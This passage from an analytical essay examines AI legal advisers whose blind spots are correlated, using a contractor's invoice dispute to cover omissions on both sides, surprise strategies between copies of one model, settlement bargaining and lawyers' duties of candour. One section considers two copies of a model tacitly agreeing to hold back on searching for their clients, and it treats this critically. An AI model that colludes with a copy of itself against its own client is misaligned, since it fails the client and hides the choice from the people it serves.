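There is no evidence that both sides in this case used the same model, so it is a poor example of a shared blind spot. According to Mississippi Free Press (2026), the city's lawyer used her firm's in-house research software, and Withers's lawyer used an AI tool to draft. Nor do the reports suggest that the two sides invented the same authorities or overlooked the same argument. False citations are also easy to catch, since anyone who looks one up will find that the cited case doesn't exist. The city's lawyer didn't check, though her firm's policy told her to, and giving one side a different model would not have changed that. The case does illustrate that an opponent may be a poor check, since in neither account does a lawyer spot the other side's false citations before the court does.

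### Do omissions on both sides cancel out?

If both AIs overlook good arguments, each side's case is weaker than it should be, and perhaps the judge ends up in the right place anyway. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, give a way to think about this. In their theory, an adversarial court decides on the difference between the most favourable evidence that each side produces. (They compare this with a neutral investigator who averages a sample of the evidence, and find that neither method is always better.)

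When both AIs miss their side's best argument, the omissions cancel out only if the two sides lose about the same amount. Suppose the contractor's best argument has a strength of 10 and the owner's has a strength of 8, so the contractor wins by 2. If both AIs miss these arguments and fall back on second-best ones with strengths of 7 and 5, the contractor still wins by 2. But if the second-best arguments have strengths of 4 and 7, the owner wins by 3.

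In the kitchen dispute, the two missed points would not cancel out. The certificate would undermine the owner's complaint about the hood, which might be worth a few thousand dollars, while the licence could defeat the whole claim against the owner. If both AIs miss both points, the owner is hurt much more than the other side. Such differences may average out over thousands of disputes, but that would not help this owner.

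And they may not average out. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) looked for racial bias in AI-written legal memos and instead found a lean towards prosecution. They took 20 real police reports of shoplifting and drug offences and made 30 versions of each with different suspects' names. They also rewrote each report to add a legal flaw, which was minor in eight reports, moderate in four and severe in eight. GPT-3.5-Turbo then wrote memos for a prosecutor or a defence lawyer from either a brief or a detailed prompt. Each combination ran 30 times, producing more than 144,000 responses.

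Each memo included a score from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 meant prosecution. With the detailed defence prompt, reports without an added flaw scored about 74 on average, only about 7 points lower than with the detailed prosecutor prompt. Under the defence prompt, a minor flaw lowered the score by 4 points, a moderate one by 6 and a severe one by 35. Of the memos that mentioned a legal problem, 36% still recommended prosecution. In one report, the police had stopped someone merely for handing out flyers on a public sidewalk, then searched them and found a gram or two of crack cocaine. The search was probably illegal, but the model stressed the seriousness of the offence and recommended prosecution.

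If a prosecutor and a public defender both rely on a model that overlooks illegal searches, the defence loses what may be its best argument and the prosecution loses nothing. Pulvino and colleagues suspect that this lean towards the prosecution comes from the training text. Charging documents and police press releases are written from the prosecution's side, more than 90% of cases end in guilty pleas, and dismissed cases produce fewer documents. If they are right, models may also lean in civil disputes towards whichever kind of party publishes more of its arguments. An insurer probably publishes more than the people who claim against it. The point about civil disputes is a guess and would need testing.

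The design limits what the scores can show about advocates, though. The defence prompts asked what the prosecutor was likely to do, not for the best defence, so "prosecute" may simply have been a good forecast. Individual memos are better evidence. In a shoplifting case, one defence memo left out the police report's statement that the defendants had paid for the items, and listed leaving without paying as a weakness, but that is one memo among thousands. The count of memos that mentioned a legal problem is also unreliable, because it came from a keyword search for ten words and phrases. These included "unconstitutional" and "weak" but not "unlawful" or "suppress", so the count could miss a memo that objected to an unlawful search.

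GPT-3.5-Turbo is also far behind the models that lawyers can use now. *Prose and Cons*, by Abrams and Choi, used 41,332 police stops that lawyers had already classified. After further training on such stops, GPT-4.1 identified illegal ones with over 90% accuracy, so a newer model can evidently learn to recognise this kind of flaw. But neither experiment tested whether it would raise the flaw unprompted when a defence lawyer asks for help with a routine drug case. Anyone who counts on omissions to cancel should first check which side they favour.

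### Leaving the remedy to the court

One reply is that an AI advocate works for one client, so what both sides miss isn't its problem. If a court worries that both sides' advisers think alike, it can bring in someone who thinks differently. This is a strong reply, because one independent reader can catch errors on both sides and has no client to please. If two correlated advisers both miss 25.8% of errors, an independent third reader who notices 70% of those reduces the share missed to 7.7%.

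The most obvious third reader is the judge, as in Aberdeen. The judge might well catch the lapsed licence, since the contractor's quotation gives the expiry date and the law on unlicensed contractors is public. The judge is less likely to find the certificate, which is in the owner's files or the landlord's, because American judges may research the law themselves but generally may not look for facts outside the record. Courts also prefer to decide the issues that the parties raise, though a judge may bring up a rule that protects the public from unlicensed builders even if neither party does. The judge probably doesn't have time to read an $18,000 invoice dispute that closely, especially now that cases generate more filings than they did before AI.

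A court can also appoint an extra advocate, as the U.S. Supreme Court does when neither party will defend the ruling under review. Everyone then knows which argument is missing, but when both sides have missed the same thing, the appointed lawyer would have to search the whole file for anything they overlooked. That could be worth the cost in a large case, but in this one the lawyer's fees might exceed the unpaid invoice.

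Amicus briefs, which outsiders file as "friends of the court", require little from the court and can bring in knowledge that neither party has. Re notes that judges already borrow from them when writing opinions. A contractors' association might file one in an appeal that could change the licensing rules, but it won't hear about an ordinary invoice dispute. Its lawyers may also be using the same AI as everyone else, and so could miss the same arguments.

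Requiring the two sides to use different models may help only modestly, because models from different companies often gave the same wrong answers on exam questions. If a different model lowered r from 0.8 to 0.5, the two advisers would still both miss 19.5% of errors, more than twice the rate for independent advisers. The rule would also be awkward to enforce, because one party would have to reveal its model before the other could avoid it. The contractor can get much of the benefit without a rule by having a second model, or better, a person, argue against the draft before filing it.

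### A neutral AI between the parties

Negotiating parties have no judge to catch what they overlook, but a neutral AI might. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* tested this in January 2026 with 344 Americans, who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In the control group, any deal a pair made was final. In the other group, GPT-4.1 read the negotiation and the deal, interviewed each person in private about what they wanted, and proposed a revised agreement, which took effect only if both accepted it.

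Both did in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). The AI left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 and added other terms, most often about when and how to pay (70 pairs) and who would handle the transfer (65). Only 12 of the original deals had included any terms besides the price. Participants with the AI rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 in the control group, and they also thought it was fairer.

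The timing probably helped. A buyer with an urgent product launch will hide the deadline while the price is open, because the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can safely mention the deadline and may learn that the seller wants a quick sale too. An earlier system did much worse. It worked out improvements from preferences that people had entered before negotiating, and of the 163 pairs whose deals could have been better, 21 improved them.

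Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention of being interviewed, which the control group did not get, or from hearing that the new offer was good for both sides. The experiment used one scenario with small stakes, and participants were told that they were not competing for the bonus, so opponents in a lawsuit would probably confide less than they did.

A bigger obstacle to using this as a cure for shared blind spots is that GPT-4.1 supplied terms left out by two people who had no AI advisers. If both had already consulted GPT-4.1, it might have had little to add. Because both people must accept any change, the AI is also limited to changes that leave neither of them worse off. It could suggest that the contractor fix the hood in return for quick payment of most of the balance, which neither party may have thought of. But the contractor would refuse any term based on the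 licence problem, because whatever the owner gained from it, the contractor would lose.

The court and a neutral AI can therefore deal with some errors in the papers and some missed bargains, but they are very unlikely to find the certificate. Only the contractor's own adviser has both the email that hints at it and a reason to follow it up, so the advocate has to do that search.

### When the judge uses the same model

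Most of the federal judges in the survey described earlier had used AI at work at least once. A judge who asks a chatbot to summarise the briefs or draft part of a ruling may no longer be an independent reader. Slaw's *Resisting the Echo Chamber* says such a judge gradually goes from author to editor, and warns that rulings may converge on the arguments that a few models tend to produce.

In *Judge AI* (2026), GPT decided appeals against a conviction in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and precedent was either for or against affirming. GPT tended to follow the precedent, and sympathy made little difference, whereas human judges in an earlier experiment affirmed more often when the defendant was unsympathetic. But each scenario gave GPT a precedent. If both parties' AIs fail to cite the precedent that matters, a model that follows whatever it has been given will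 follow the wrong one.

The model described earlier notices 70% of errors with probability 0.97 and the rest with probability 0.07, so two copies would both miss 26% of errors. If the judge relies on a third copy and adds nothing, the share missed by everyone falls only to 24.1%. A judge who reads the file independently and notices 70% of errors would reduce it to 7.8%, and one who notices only 30% would still reduce it to 18.2%.

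The third copy might do better than this in practice, because the judge has both sides' papers and can ask it what neither brief has addressed, which calls for a wider search than summarising the arguments. Still, the judge's own reading is most useful if it happens before the judge sees the chatbot's list. A judge who has already noted a question about the licence can ask the model or the contractor about it.

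## What happens when both advisers follow the same strategy

An AI advocate that searches for neglected arguments could lead with whichever one the other side's AI is least likely to expect. But the owner can apply the same rule by asking its copy of the model what it would argue if it were advising the contractor and wanted to catch the owner off guard. If the two copies reason alike, the answer may well be the argument that the contractor is about to use.

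### A surprise that a copy can foresee

Suppose the contractor has time at the hearing to develop only one main argument. It can be the usual one, that the owner cooks in the kitchen every night, or the uncommon one, that the owner certified the work to the landlord. The owner has time to prepare a thorough answer to only one of them. The table gives made-up probabilities that the contractor wins.

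| | Owner prepares for the usual argument | Owner prepares for the uncommon argument |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor leads with the usual argument | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Contractor leads with the uncommon argument | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If the owner prepares for the usual argument, leading with the uncommon one raises the contractor's chance from 0.5 to 0.6. But an owner who knows that the contractor's AI always leads with the uncommon argument will prepare for that one, and the contractor's chance falls to 0.3. Always leading with the usual argument is safer, because the contractor's chance is still 0.5 when the owner prepares for it.

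Thinking further ahead doesn't settle what each side should do, because in every cell of the table one side would do better by switching. Once the owner prepares for the uncommon argument, the contractor should go back to the usual one, winning 80% of the time. The owner should then prepare for the usual one, the contractor should return to the uncommon one, and so on.

The contractor can escape this by being unpredictable. If the contractor leads with the usual argument with probability *q*, the chance of winning is

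$$0.5q + 0.6(1-q) \quad \text{or} \quad 0.8q + 0.3(1-q),$$

depending on whether the owner prepares for the usual or the uncommon argument. At *q* = 0.5 both equal 0.55. So a contractor who tosses a fair coin wins 55% of the time whatever the owner does, even if the owner knows about the coin, and no other value of *q* guarantees as much. The owner's best plan is to prepare for the usual argument five times in six, which holds the contractor to 55% with either argument.

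An AI that has some idea of what its opponent will do can do better than choosing at random. If *f* is the chance that the owner prepares for the uncommon argument, leading with that argument wins with probability 0.6 − 0.3*f*, and leading with the usual one wins with probability 0.5 + 0.3*f*. The uncommon argument is therefore the better choice only if *f* is below one in six, or about 17%. The earlier estimates for the lapsed licence ranged from 6.5% to 20.5%, which would fall on both sides of that threshold. But those were the chances that an adviser would think of a point when asked for the owner's case, and an owner who expects a surprise and asks the chatbot to look for one is more likely to be ready.

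### What the game leaves out

The contractor can usually put both arguments in a brief, and the owner can usually read the brief before answering it. In the kitchen dispute, the owner might learn of the surprise argument even sooner, because the contractor has to ask the owner or the landlord for the certificate, and asking reveals the argument. An advocate has to choose between the arguments, as in the game, only when space or time is short, such as in ten minutes before a judge or the opening of a public debate.

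The figures also describe an uncommon argument that is weak once the owner has prepared for it, but some uncommon arguments stay strong. Suppose the certificate is so damaging that the contractor wins 60% of the time whether or not the owner has prepared. Then the contractor can lead with it every time and lose nothing if the owner expects it. Choosing an argument because it is hard to answer therefore works just as well against a copy of the same adviser, while choosing one because it is unexpected defeats itself.

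The two copies also differ in the private facts they have. The owner's copy can't reproduce an argument that depends on the contractor's site diary, so the contractor's choice of argument will look partly random to the owner. This unpredictability partly replaces the coin toss, which few clients would want their adviser to use.

### How well models avoid their own copies

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can become less predictable when they have a reason to. They asked 16 models and 301 people in the United States to name something in each of 12 categories, such as a city, a colour, a disease or a positive number. In the picking condition, any valid answer would do. In the coordination condition, participants earned a reward for giving the same answer as another participant of their kind, human or AI, and in the divergence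 condition for giving a different one. People could earn a $1 bonus, while the models were only told in the prompt that they would receive one. Each model answered every question 50 times in each condition, for a total of 28,800 answers.

The agreement rate is the chance that two independent answers match.

| | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
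| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models adjusted to the reward in both directions. When they were rewarded for matching, for example, the share of their answers that named the number 1 rose from about 6% to 79%. But when they were rewarded for differing, copies of a model still matched almost seven times as often as people did. The models' written reasoning was usually sensible. When rewarded for differing, they mostly reasoned about choosing something obscure, but two copies that do this tend to choose the same thing. An AI advocate trying to surprise its own copy would have this problem too.

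Telling the models that they faced an identical copy reduced matches by only 2 percentage points. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, reduced them further, but people still matched less often. The models had plenty of answers to choose from, and most could list close to 100 in the larger categories. When the researchers had each model write such a list and then pick from it at random, two copies matched 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models in the divergence condition. When only one copy used a list, the rate was 4%, the same as for two people.

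The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to predict. In the divergence condition, the ten tested models that reason in writing before answering matched their own copies about 17% of the time on average, compared with about 44% for the other six. Some of the improvement over the picking condition may also have come from thinking rather than from the reward, because only the coordination and divergence prompts told the models to think thoroughly. Adding that instruction to the picking prompt lowered agreement between copies from 57% to 45%.

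Both players in this experiment wanted to differ, but in a lawsuit the contractor wants to differ and the owner wants to match. The 27% is still a useful guide to how easily the owner could guess, because it is about how often an owner would succeed by asking a copy the contractor's question once and preparing for the answer. An owner who asks many times and prepares for the most common answer would do at least as well on average, and could also prepare for the next few. Arguments are easier to guess than cities in that only a few uncommon ones in a dispute are likely to be any good, but private documents make them harder to guess.

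### When the best adviser for each side is worse for both

The parties could avoid all this by using different advisers, but each has a reason not to. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how this can happen in hiring. In its model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

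Kleinberg and Raghavan consider two firms that hire one after the other, each using either its evaluators or an algorithm to rank candidates. They prove that for evaluators of any given accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should use whatever the other does, even though the firms would hire better people on average if both used their evaluators. The proof needs two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate in either ranking must be better on average than the second candidate in that ranking. The firm that hires second must also do better on average when the other firm used a less accurate ranking.

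If both firms use the same algorithm, the loss comes from the second hire. The firm that hires second gets the second name on a list the other firm has already used, when a fresh ranking might have been worth more. For the same reason, a committee with two posts to fill may do better to fill one, then meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates from scratch. Ballestero and colleagues give an example with two equally informative sources, CVs and application letters. If the firms' AIs read different sources, 73% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69% if both read the same source.

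Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose their advisers selfishly, the total value of the people hired is at least half the best achievable total. (Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper.) This holds for any number of firms and sources of advice, in any equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no firm gains by changing its adviser alone. The price of anarchy is the best achievable total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, so it is at most 2. It comes close to 2 only in an extreme example with many firms.

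This fairly reassuring result assumes that, for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to put the better one ahead as the worse one. If the right order is only 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the limit becomes 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², which is 5 at δ = 0.5. With no restriction on the advice, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. A model that regularly ranks a good kind of argument below a bad one, as GPT-3.5 may have done with illegal searches, would violate the assumption.

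Something similar can happen in a dispute. By the earlier formula, two independent advisers who each catch 70% of errors will both miss 9% of them. Suppose each side switches to a copy of the same AI, which catches 80%, and the correlation between the copies' misses is 0.8. Each side has made a reasonable choice and has a better adviser, but both advisers now miss 16.8% of errors, so the judge hears about fewer of them.

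We can't use the hiring results to decide what the parties as a group should want, though, because everyone gains in those models when firms hire better people, whereas the contractor and the owner are only dividing $18,000 between them.

### One rule for both sides

A developer that sells the model to both contractors and owners chooses one rule for all of them. In a purely win-lose dispute, the two sides' chances of winning add up to 100% under any rule, so a rule that makes the contractor 5 percentage points more likely to win makes the owner 5 points less likely to win. The developer therefore can't make its clients as a group win more often by having the model help each of them win.

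Someone who is equally likely to end up on either side should therefore ignore the partisan gains. They would care whether the right side wins more often, how much the arguing costs and whether the rule favours one kind of party. The surprise game doesn't show whether the right side wins more often. Contractors who toss a coin win 55% of the time and those who always lead with the usual argument win 50%, but whether that is an improvement depends on how many of them deserve to win, which the table doesn't show.

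Making decisions more accurate can make disputes more expensive. Suppose, again with invented figures, that telling every copy to search for uncommon arguments costs each side $200 in fees and reading time, and raises the share of correct decisions from 80% to 84%. Over 1,000 disputes, the two sides spend $400,000 and the courts avoid 40 errors, which is $10,000 for each error avoided. That may be worth spending when $18,000 is at stake in each dispute, but clearly not when $900 is. If the search cost each side $20, it would be hard to object to. It would not be worth any expense if it produced mostly weak arguments that took the judge's time and changed no decisions.

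When both advisers follow the same strategy, their gains cancel in total, but one kind of party can still benefit more than another. If a model overlooks more good arguments for defendants than for prosecutors, a search that finds the missing arguments on both sides will mostly help defendants. That would be a reason to adopt it, since defendants were missing arguments they should have had. Selling the search as an expensive extra is harder to defend, because then it helps whoever can pay.

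A developer also has a commercial reason to care whether its users win, because it doesn't supply both sides of every dispute. On the rough Texas figures, 39% of attorneys use ChatGPT, so both opposing attorneys would use it in about 15% of disputes and exactly one would in about 48%. In that 48%, a rule that helps its users win harms the other side's clients, and a company that gave up this advantage alone might lose business to a rival that didn't. But the gains cancel out across all the parties, which is a reason for courts or professional bodies to set such rules for every product.

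### Whether two copies could agree to hold back

Searching can also become an arms race. Suppose a thorough search costs either the contractor or the owner $1,000, and a party that searches alone gains 10 percentage points, worth $1,800 in an $18,000 dispute. That party ends up $800 ahead and the other $1,800 behind. If both search, the gains cancel and each is $1,000 worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each party still does better by searching, whatever the other does. It gains $800 if the other party doesn't search, and loses $1,000 instead of $1,800 if the other party does.

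Hofstadter (1985) argued that sufficiently rational players, whom he called superrational, would escape the prisoner's dilemma. Two people who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If the dilemma likewise has one rational answer, a player who reaches it can expect the other to reach it too. They will then either both cooperate or both defect, and both do better if they cooperate. Hofstadter tried the dilemma on twenty people, each of whom would earn $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Six cooperated and got $15 each, while the fourteen who defected got $43 each.

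Two copies of a model seem closer to the ideal than Hofstadter's twenty people did. If they were superrational, both would skip the search and save their clients $1,000 each. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a more mechanical route to the same result, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. If both submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting something else.

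Tennenholtz also proved that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others can hold that player to. This helps a great deal in the arms race but not in the surprise game, where the contractor can secure a 55% chance of winning and the owner 45%. Because these chances add up to 100%, any deal that gave one of them more would give the other less than they could get without a deal. Two copies on opposite sides can therefore both gain from a deal only where they can save costs or increase the total to be divided.

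Even then, an AI advocate can rarely rely on the other side's restraint, because it usually can't read the other side's instructions or tell which model the other side is using. Tennenholtz's programs also cooperate only if their code matches exactly. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), they would defect against each other if one was written in C++ and the other in Python. That paper constructs programs that cooperate without being identical, but they still have to reason about each other's code.

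Advisers can also be partly similar. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) develops a theory in which a player treats its own change of strategy as evidence that similar players will change too. The theory gives the ordinary game-theoretic result when players have no similarity, and it requires exact copies to play whichever strategy is best if everyone plays it. A simplified version applies to the arms race. Suppose neither side is searching, and that if the contractor's AI starts, the owner's AI also starts with probability *b*. Starting is then worth 800(1 − *b*) − 1,000*b* dollars, so holding back is better when *b* is above about 44%.

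Two copies might well pass that threshold, but the theory is less useful against another company's model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with identical prompts, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Anthropic's models cooperated in 69% to 72% of rounds, and Google's in 8% to 57%.

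The contractor and the owner also face different problems, even with the same model. The owner's AI could find the lapsed licence and defeat the whole claim, while the contractor's AI could find a certificate that helps with the hood. The owner has more to gain from searching, so the same logic need not lead both copies to hold back. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) extends superrational reasoning to players in unequal positions. It also points out that two programs may be identical now but might not have been if one player had chosen differently. A client can change only one copy by changing the prompt, but a developer who changes the model changes both and so doesn't need Hofstadter's argument.

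A more basic objection to copies holding back together is that each client saves $1,000 by not paying for a search for arguments that might show who is right. The contractor hired an adviser to make a case, and would be entitled to an explanation if that adviser went easy on the owner because it expected the owner's adviser, a copy of itself, to do the same.

### How a hidden argument can prevent a settlement

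Most arguments in a dispute never reach a judge, because the parties settle. *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations* (Gans, 2024) uses a standard condition for settlement. If each side pays its own costs, as is usual in America, the parties can settle when the gap between their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, multiplied by the amount at stake, is no larger than their combined trial costs.

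Suppose a trial over $100,000 would cost each side $10,000. The plaintiff estimates a 60% chance of winning, so a trial is worth $60,000 − $10,000 = $50,000 to the plaintiff. The defendant puts the plaintiff's chances at 45% and so expects a trial to cost $45,000 + $10,000 = $55,000. Both would therefore prefer any settlement between $50,000 and $55,000 to a trial. Then suppose the plaintiff's AI finds an uncommon argument that raises the plaintiff's estimate to 70%. If the defendant hears of it, the defendant's estimate rises to 55%.

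| Who knows the argument | Least the plaintiff will accept | Most the defendant will pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | $50,000 | $55,000 | Settlement, at $52,500 if they split the difference |
| The plaintiff only | $60,000 | $55,000 | Trial |
| Both sides | $60,000 | $65,000 | Settlement, at $62,500 if they split the difference |

A plaintiff who saves the argument for trial prevents a settlement and costs the two sides a combined $20,000. The pattern is the same if the loser pays both sides' costs, as in England, but the range of possible settlements is narrower. When neither side knows the argument, for example, it shrinks to between $52,000 and $54,000.

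Raising the argument early is often in the plaintiff's own interest, since it leads to a settlement of $62,500, while a trial with the argument still hidden is worth $60,000. But the plaintiff's 70% chance of winning may depend on surprise. If it would fall to 65% once the defendant had time to prepare, splitting the difference would give $60,000, and the plaintiff would gain nothing by raising the argument early. If it would fall further, hiding the argument is better for the plaintiff but worse for the two sides together. An AI that advises a client on timing should therefore estimate how much the client's chances would fall if the other side had time to prepare a reply.

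In Gans's model, one party buys an AI's perfect forecast of the trial. The buyer gains nothing by hiding a favourable forecast, and so shows it to the other side. Hiding an unfavourable one doesn't work, because the other side infers from the buyer's silence that the forecast was bad. This inference requires the other side to know that the forecast exists. A defendant who has never thought of the uncommon argument can't infer anything from the plaintiff's failure to mention it.

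Two copies of one model can make settlement easier, because a defendant whose copy finds the argument will reach the last row of the table without being told about it. They can also make settlement too easy, because if both copies overlook the argument, the parties settle at $52,500, which is $10,000 less than if both had known. Both parties may be pleased with the deal, and no judge will read the file.

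## What the AI owes its client, the other side and the court

Professional rules for human lawyers settle much of what an advocate should do when an opponent overlooks something. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which American states have adopted with various changes. The rules bind lawyers, so if the contractor's lawyer uses an AI, the lawyer answers for the result. If the contractor sues alone with a chatbot's help, the rules bind nobody on that side, although a court can still penalise the contractor for a false or baseless filing. The rules are only an analogy for the chatbot itself, but a useful one, because they treat arguing, warning and disclosing very differently.

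### Arguing: how hard an advocate must look

Rule 3.1 lets a lawyer make any argument that has a non-frivolous basis in law and fact, including a good-faith argument for changing the law. An argument isn't frivolous merely because it is unusual or the lawyer expects it to lose. So the contractor's lawyer may use the landlord's certificate once there is evidence that it exists. One line in an email is enough reason to ask the owner for the certificate, but not to tell the judge that the owner signed one.

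It is less clear whether a lawyer has to find such an argument in the first place. Rule 1.1 requires the thoroughness and preparation that a case reasonably needs, and Rule 1.3 requires reasonable diligence. The ABA's comment on Rule 1.3 says that a lawyer need not press for every possible advantage. A lawyer who misses the certificate after studying the file has probably broken neither rule, but one who forwards a chatbot's first list of arguments without opening the file may well have broken both.

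The ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their tool can and cannot do, and how much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. The committee worried mostly about wrong output, such as the invented citations that had already led to sanctions, but it also told lawyers to correct drafts that omit controlling authority. That instruction seems easy to extend to missing arguments. In the newspaper debates described earlier, even a model's varied essays typically covered only about half of the humans' main arguments, so a lawyer who knows this and still treats the model's list as complete is not being very thorough.

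The client still has a say in how to use what the search finds. Under Rule 1.2, which IADC's *Current Ethics Challenges and Best Practices* reproduces, a lawyer follows the client's decisions about the objectives of the case. Perhaps the contractor hopes to win more work from the landlord and would rather give up the argument than bring the landlord into court. An AI advocate should therefore raise the uncommon argument with its client before raising it with anyone else.

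### Warning the client

Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to explain a matter well enough for the client to make informed decisions. A lawyer who notices that the licence may have lapsed therefore has to tell the client, however unlikely the owner is to notice.

The contractor could lose more than the unpaid invoice. Under section 7031 of California's Business and Professions Code, a contractor who sues for payment must allege that they held a licence throughout the work. The same section lets a customer sue to recover money already paid to an unlicensed contractor. If the kitchen is in California, the contractor could lose the $18,000 and then have to pay back the $42,000.

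A warning protects the client but may do nothing for the owner. Suppose the licence did lapse, no exception applies, and the owner's side has the 6.5% chance of raising the lapse estimated earlier. Suppose also that the contractor wins half the time if nobody raises it. On average, suing then brings in about $8,400 (0.935 × 0.5 × $18,000) and loses about $2,700 (0.065 × $42,000), ignoring legal fees and the chance that the judge notices. A client who cared only about money might sue despite the warning. To sue in California, the contractor would have to make a false allegation, which an honest adviser would refuse to write. In a state where the owner has to raise the lapse as a defence, the contractor could keep quiet, and only a duty to the court might prevent that.

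### Disclosing to the court

*Rule 3.3* requires a lawyer to tell the court about legal authority from the controlling jurisdiction that the lawyer knows to be directly adverse to the client, if opposing counsel has not disclosed it. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* explains that this applies even when the other side has missed the case. The rule therefore already covers some of what an opponent misses, but only directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction.

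Bayer (2008) points out in *The Duty of Candor* that "legal authority" includes statutes, regulations and administrative rulings as well as cases, so the law against unlicensed contractors counts. The authority must also control the court hearing the case, and the North Carolina State Bar concluded that this excludes rulings by courts at the same level or below. If a trial judge in the next county recently threw out a similar claim, the contractor's lawyer need not mention it.

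A lawyer might object that the statute isn't "directly adverse" as long as nobody has questioned the licence. The ABA's Formal Opinion 280 (1949) suggests asking whether a reasonable judge would feel misled by the lawyer's silence. A judge who awarded $18,000 and then learned that the lawyer had known of both the statute and the lapse probably would. The lawyer can cite the statute and still argue that an exception applies. *II. Appellate Lawyers and the Truth* notes that Rule 3.3(c) places the duty to the court above the lawyer's other obligations, including confidentiality, so that duty prevails even if the client objects.

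In an ordinary hearing, a lawyer may not lie about a fact such as the expiry date but usually need not volunteer it. The duty is stricter in an ex parte proceeding, where the judge hears only one side. Suppose the contractor asks a judge to freeze the owner's bank account before the owner learns of the request. Rule 3.3(d) then requires the contractor's lawyer to disclose every known material fact that the judge needs for an informed decision, including unfavourable ones. The Texas version, *Rule 3.03 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, covers only unprivileged facts, but a date printed on a quotation that the owner also has would not be privileged.

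| Part of the licence problem | Ordinary hearing | Hearing without the owner | Settlement talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statute that bars the claim | Cite it if the owner doesn't | Cite it | No duty to mention it |
| The date the licence expired | No duty to volunteer it | Disclose it | No duty to volunteer it |
| The argument that even a short lapse defeats the whole claim | No duty to make it | No duty to make it | No duty to make it |

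The last row matters most for shared blind spots. Under the official comment, as published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, a lawyer need not give "a disinterested exposition of the law". Once the statute is before the judge, the contractor's lawyer can leave the owner to work out how to use it. Law is treated differently from arguments because a court that misses a controlling statute gets the law wrong, and other people may later rely on its ruling. They have no such interest in whether the contractor makes the owner's arguments. The comment, which Kansas Courts' *Rule 3.3* also reproduces, presents legal argument as a discussion with a common purpose.

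The duty also covers only authority that the lawyer actually knows about. A lawyer could be tempted to tell an AI not to look for authority against the client, since anything it finds may have to go to the judge. That would avoid the duty of disclosure, but it would leave the client without a warning and probably breach the lawyer's duty of competence. An AI that finds the statute should say so near the top of its answer. If it mentions the statute only on page 30, the lawyer may file the papers without knowing about it.

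A contractor without a lawyer has no duty under Rule 3.3. A reasonable default is for the chatbot to include the statute in the draft, with the best answer to it, and explain that judges dislike having to find unfavorable law themselves. The contractor may take the statute out, but the chatbot should still refuse to write that nothing in the law bars the claim.

### Is an opponent with the same blind spots partly absent?

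A more ambitious argument draws on the duty in ex parte hearings, where, according to *IV. Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings*, the judge depends wholly on the one lawyer present for the facts. If the owner's AI misses everything the contractor's AI misses, and also much of what the contractor's AI found only by searching, the judge depends on the contractor almost as much. On that view, the contractor's AI should disclose what it knows, at least on the points the owner's AI misses.

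The analogy is right about the judge's position, but the owner is still taking part in the case. They know about the claim and can hire a lawyer, ask the chatbot a second question and appeal. The absent party in an ex parte hearing can do none of this until the judge has made an order.

It is also hard to say how likely an opponent must be to miss an argument before the other side has to disclose it. In the invented figures used earlier, a copy of the contractor's model raises the licence 2% of the time and a human expert raises it 20% of the time. If an owner who relies on the copy counts as 98% absent, an owner who relies on the expert counts as 80% absent, and the contractor would owe disclosure to both. Lawyers have never owed that disclosure to an opponent whose lawyer is merely mediocre.

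Taken seriously, the analogy would also require the AI to do more than share what it has found. A lawyer can break the ex parte rule by a careless omission, and there is some authority that failing to investigate is enough. The contractor and the owner would then each be paying to investigate the other's case. Even so, Rule 3.3(d) is about facts, so it would give the judge the expiry date but not a neglected argument about why the date matters, which is what correlated advisers are most likely to leave out.

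The analogy still holds in a limited way. If an AI has good evidence that the judge is hearing only one side, for example because the owner hasn't answered the complaint or keeps sending blank forms, it should be more careful to state the facts fully. That evidence comes from the proceedings themselves and is much stronger than a guess about which chatbot the owner uses.

### Telling the other party

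In settlement talks there is no court to inform, and Rule 4.1 requires disclosure only where silence would assist a client's crime or fraud. The rule also forbids false statements of material fact or law to other people. In Formal Opinion 94-387 (1994), the ABA considered a case similar to the licence problem, in which a lawyer is negotiating over a claim that the client brought too late and the other side hasn't noticed. The lawyer has no duty to tell them, and would breach duties to the client by doing so without the client's consent.

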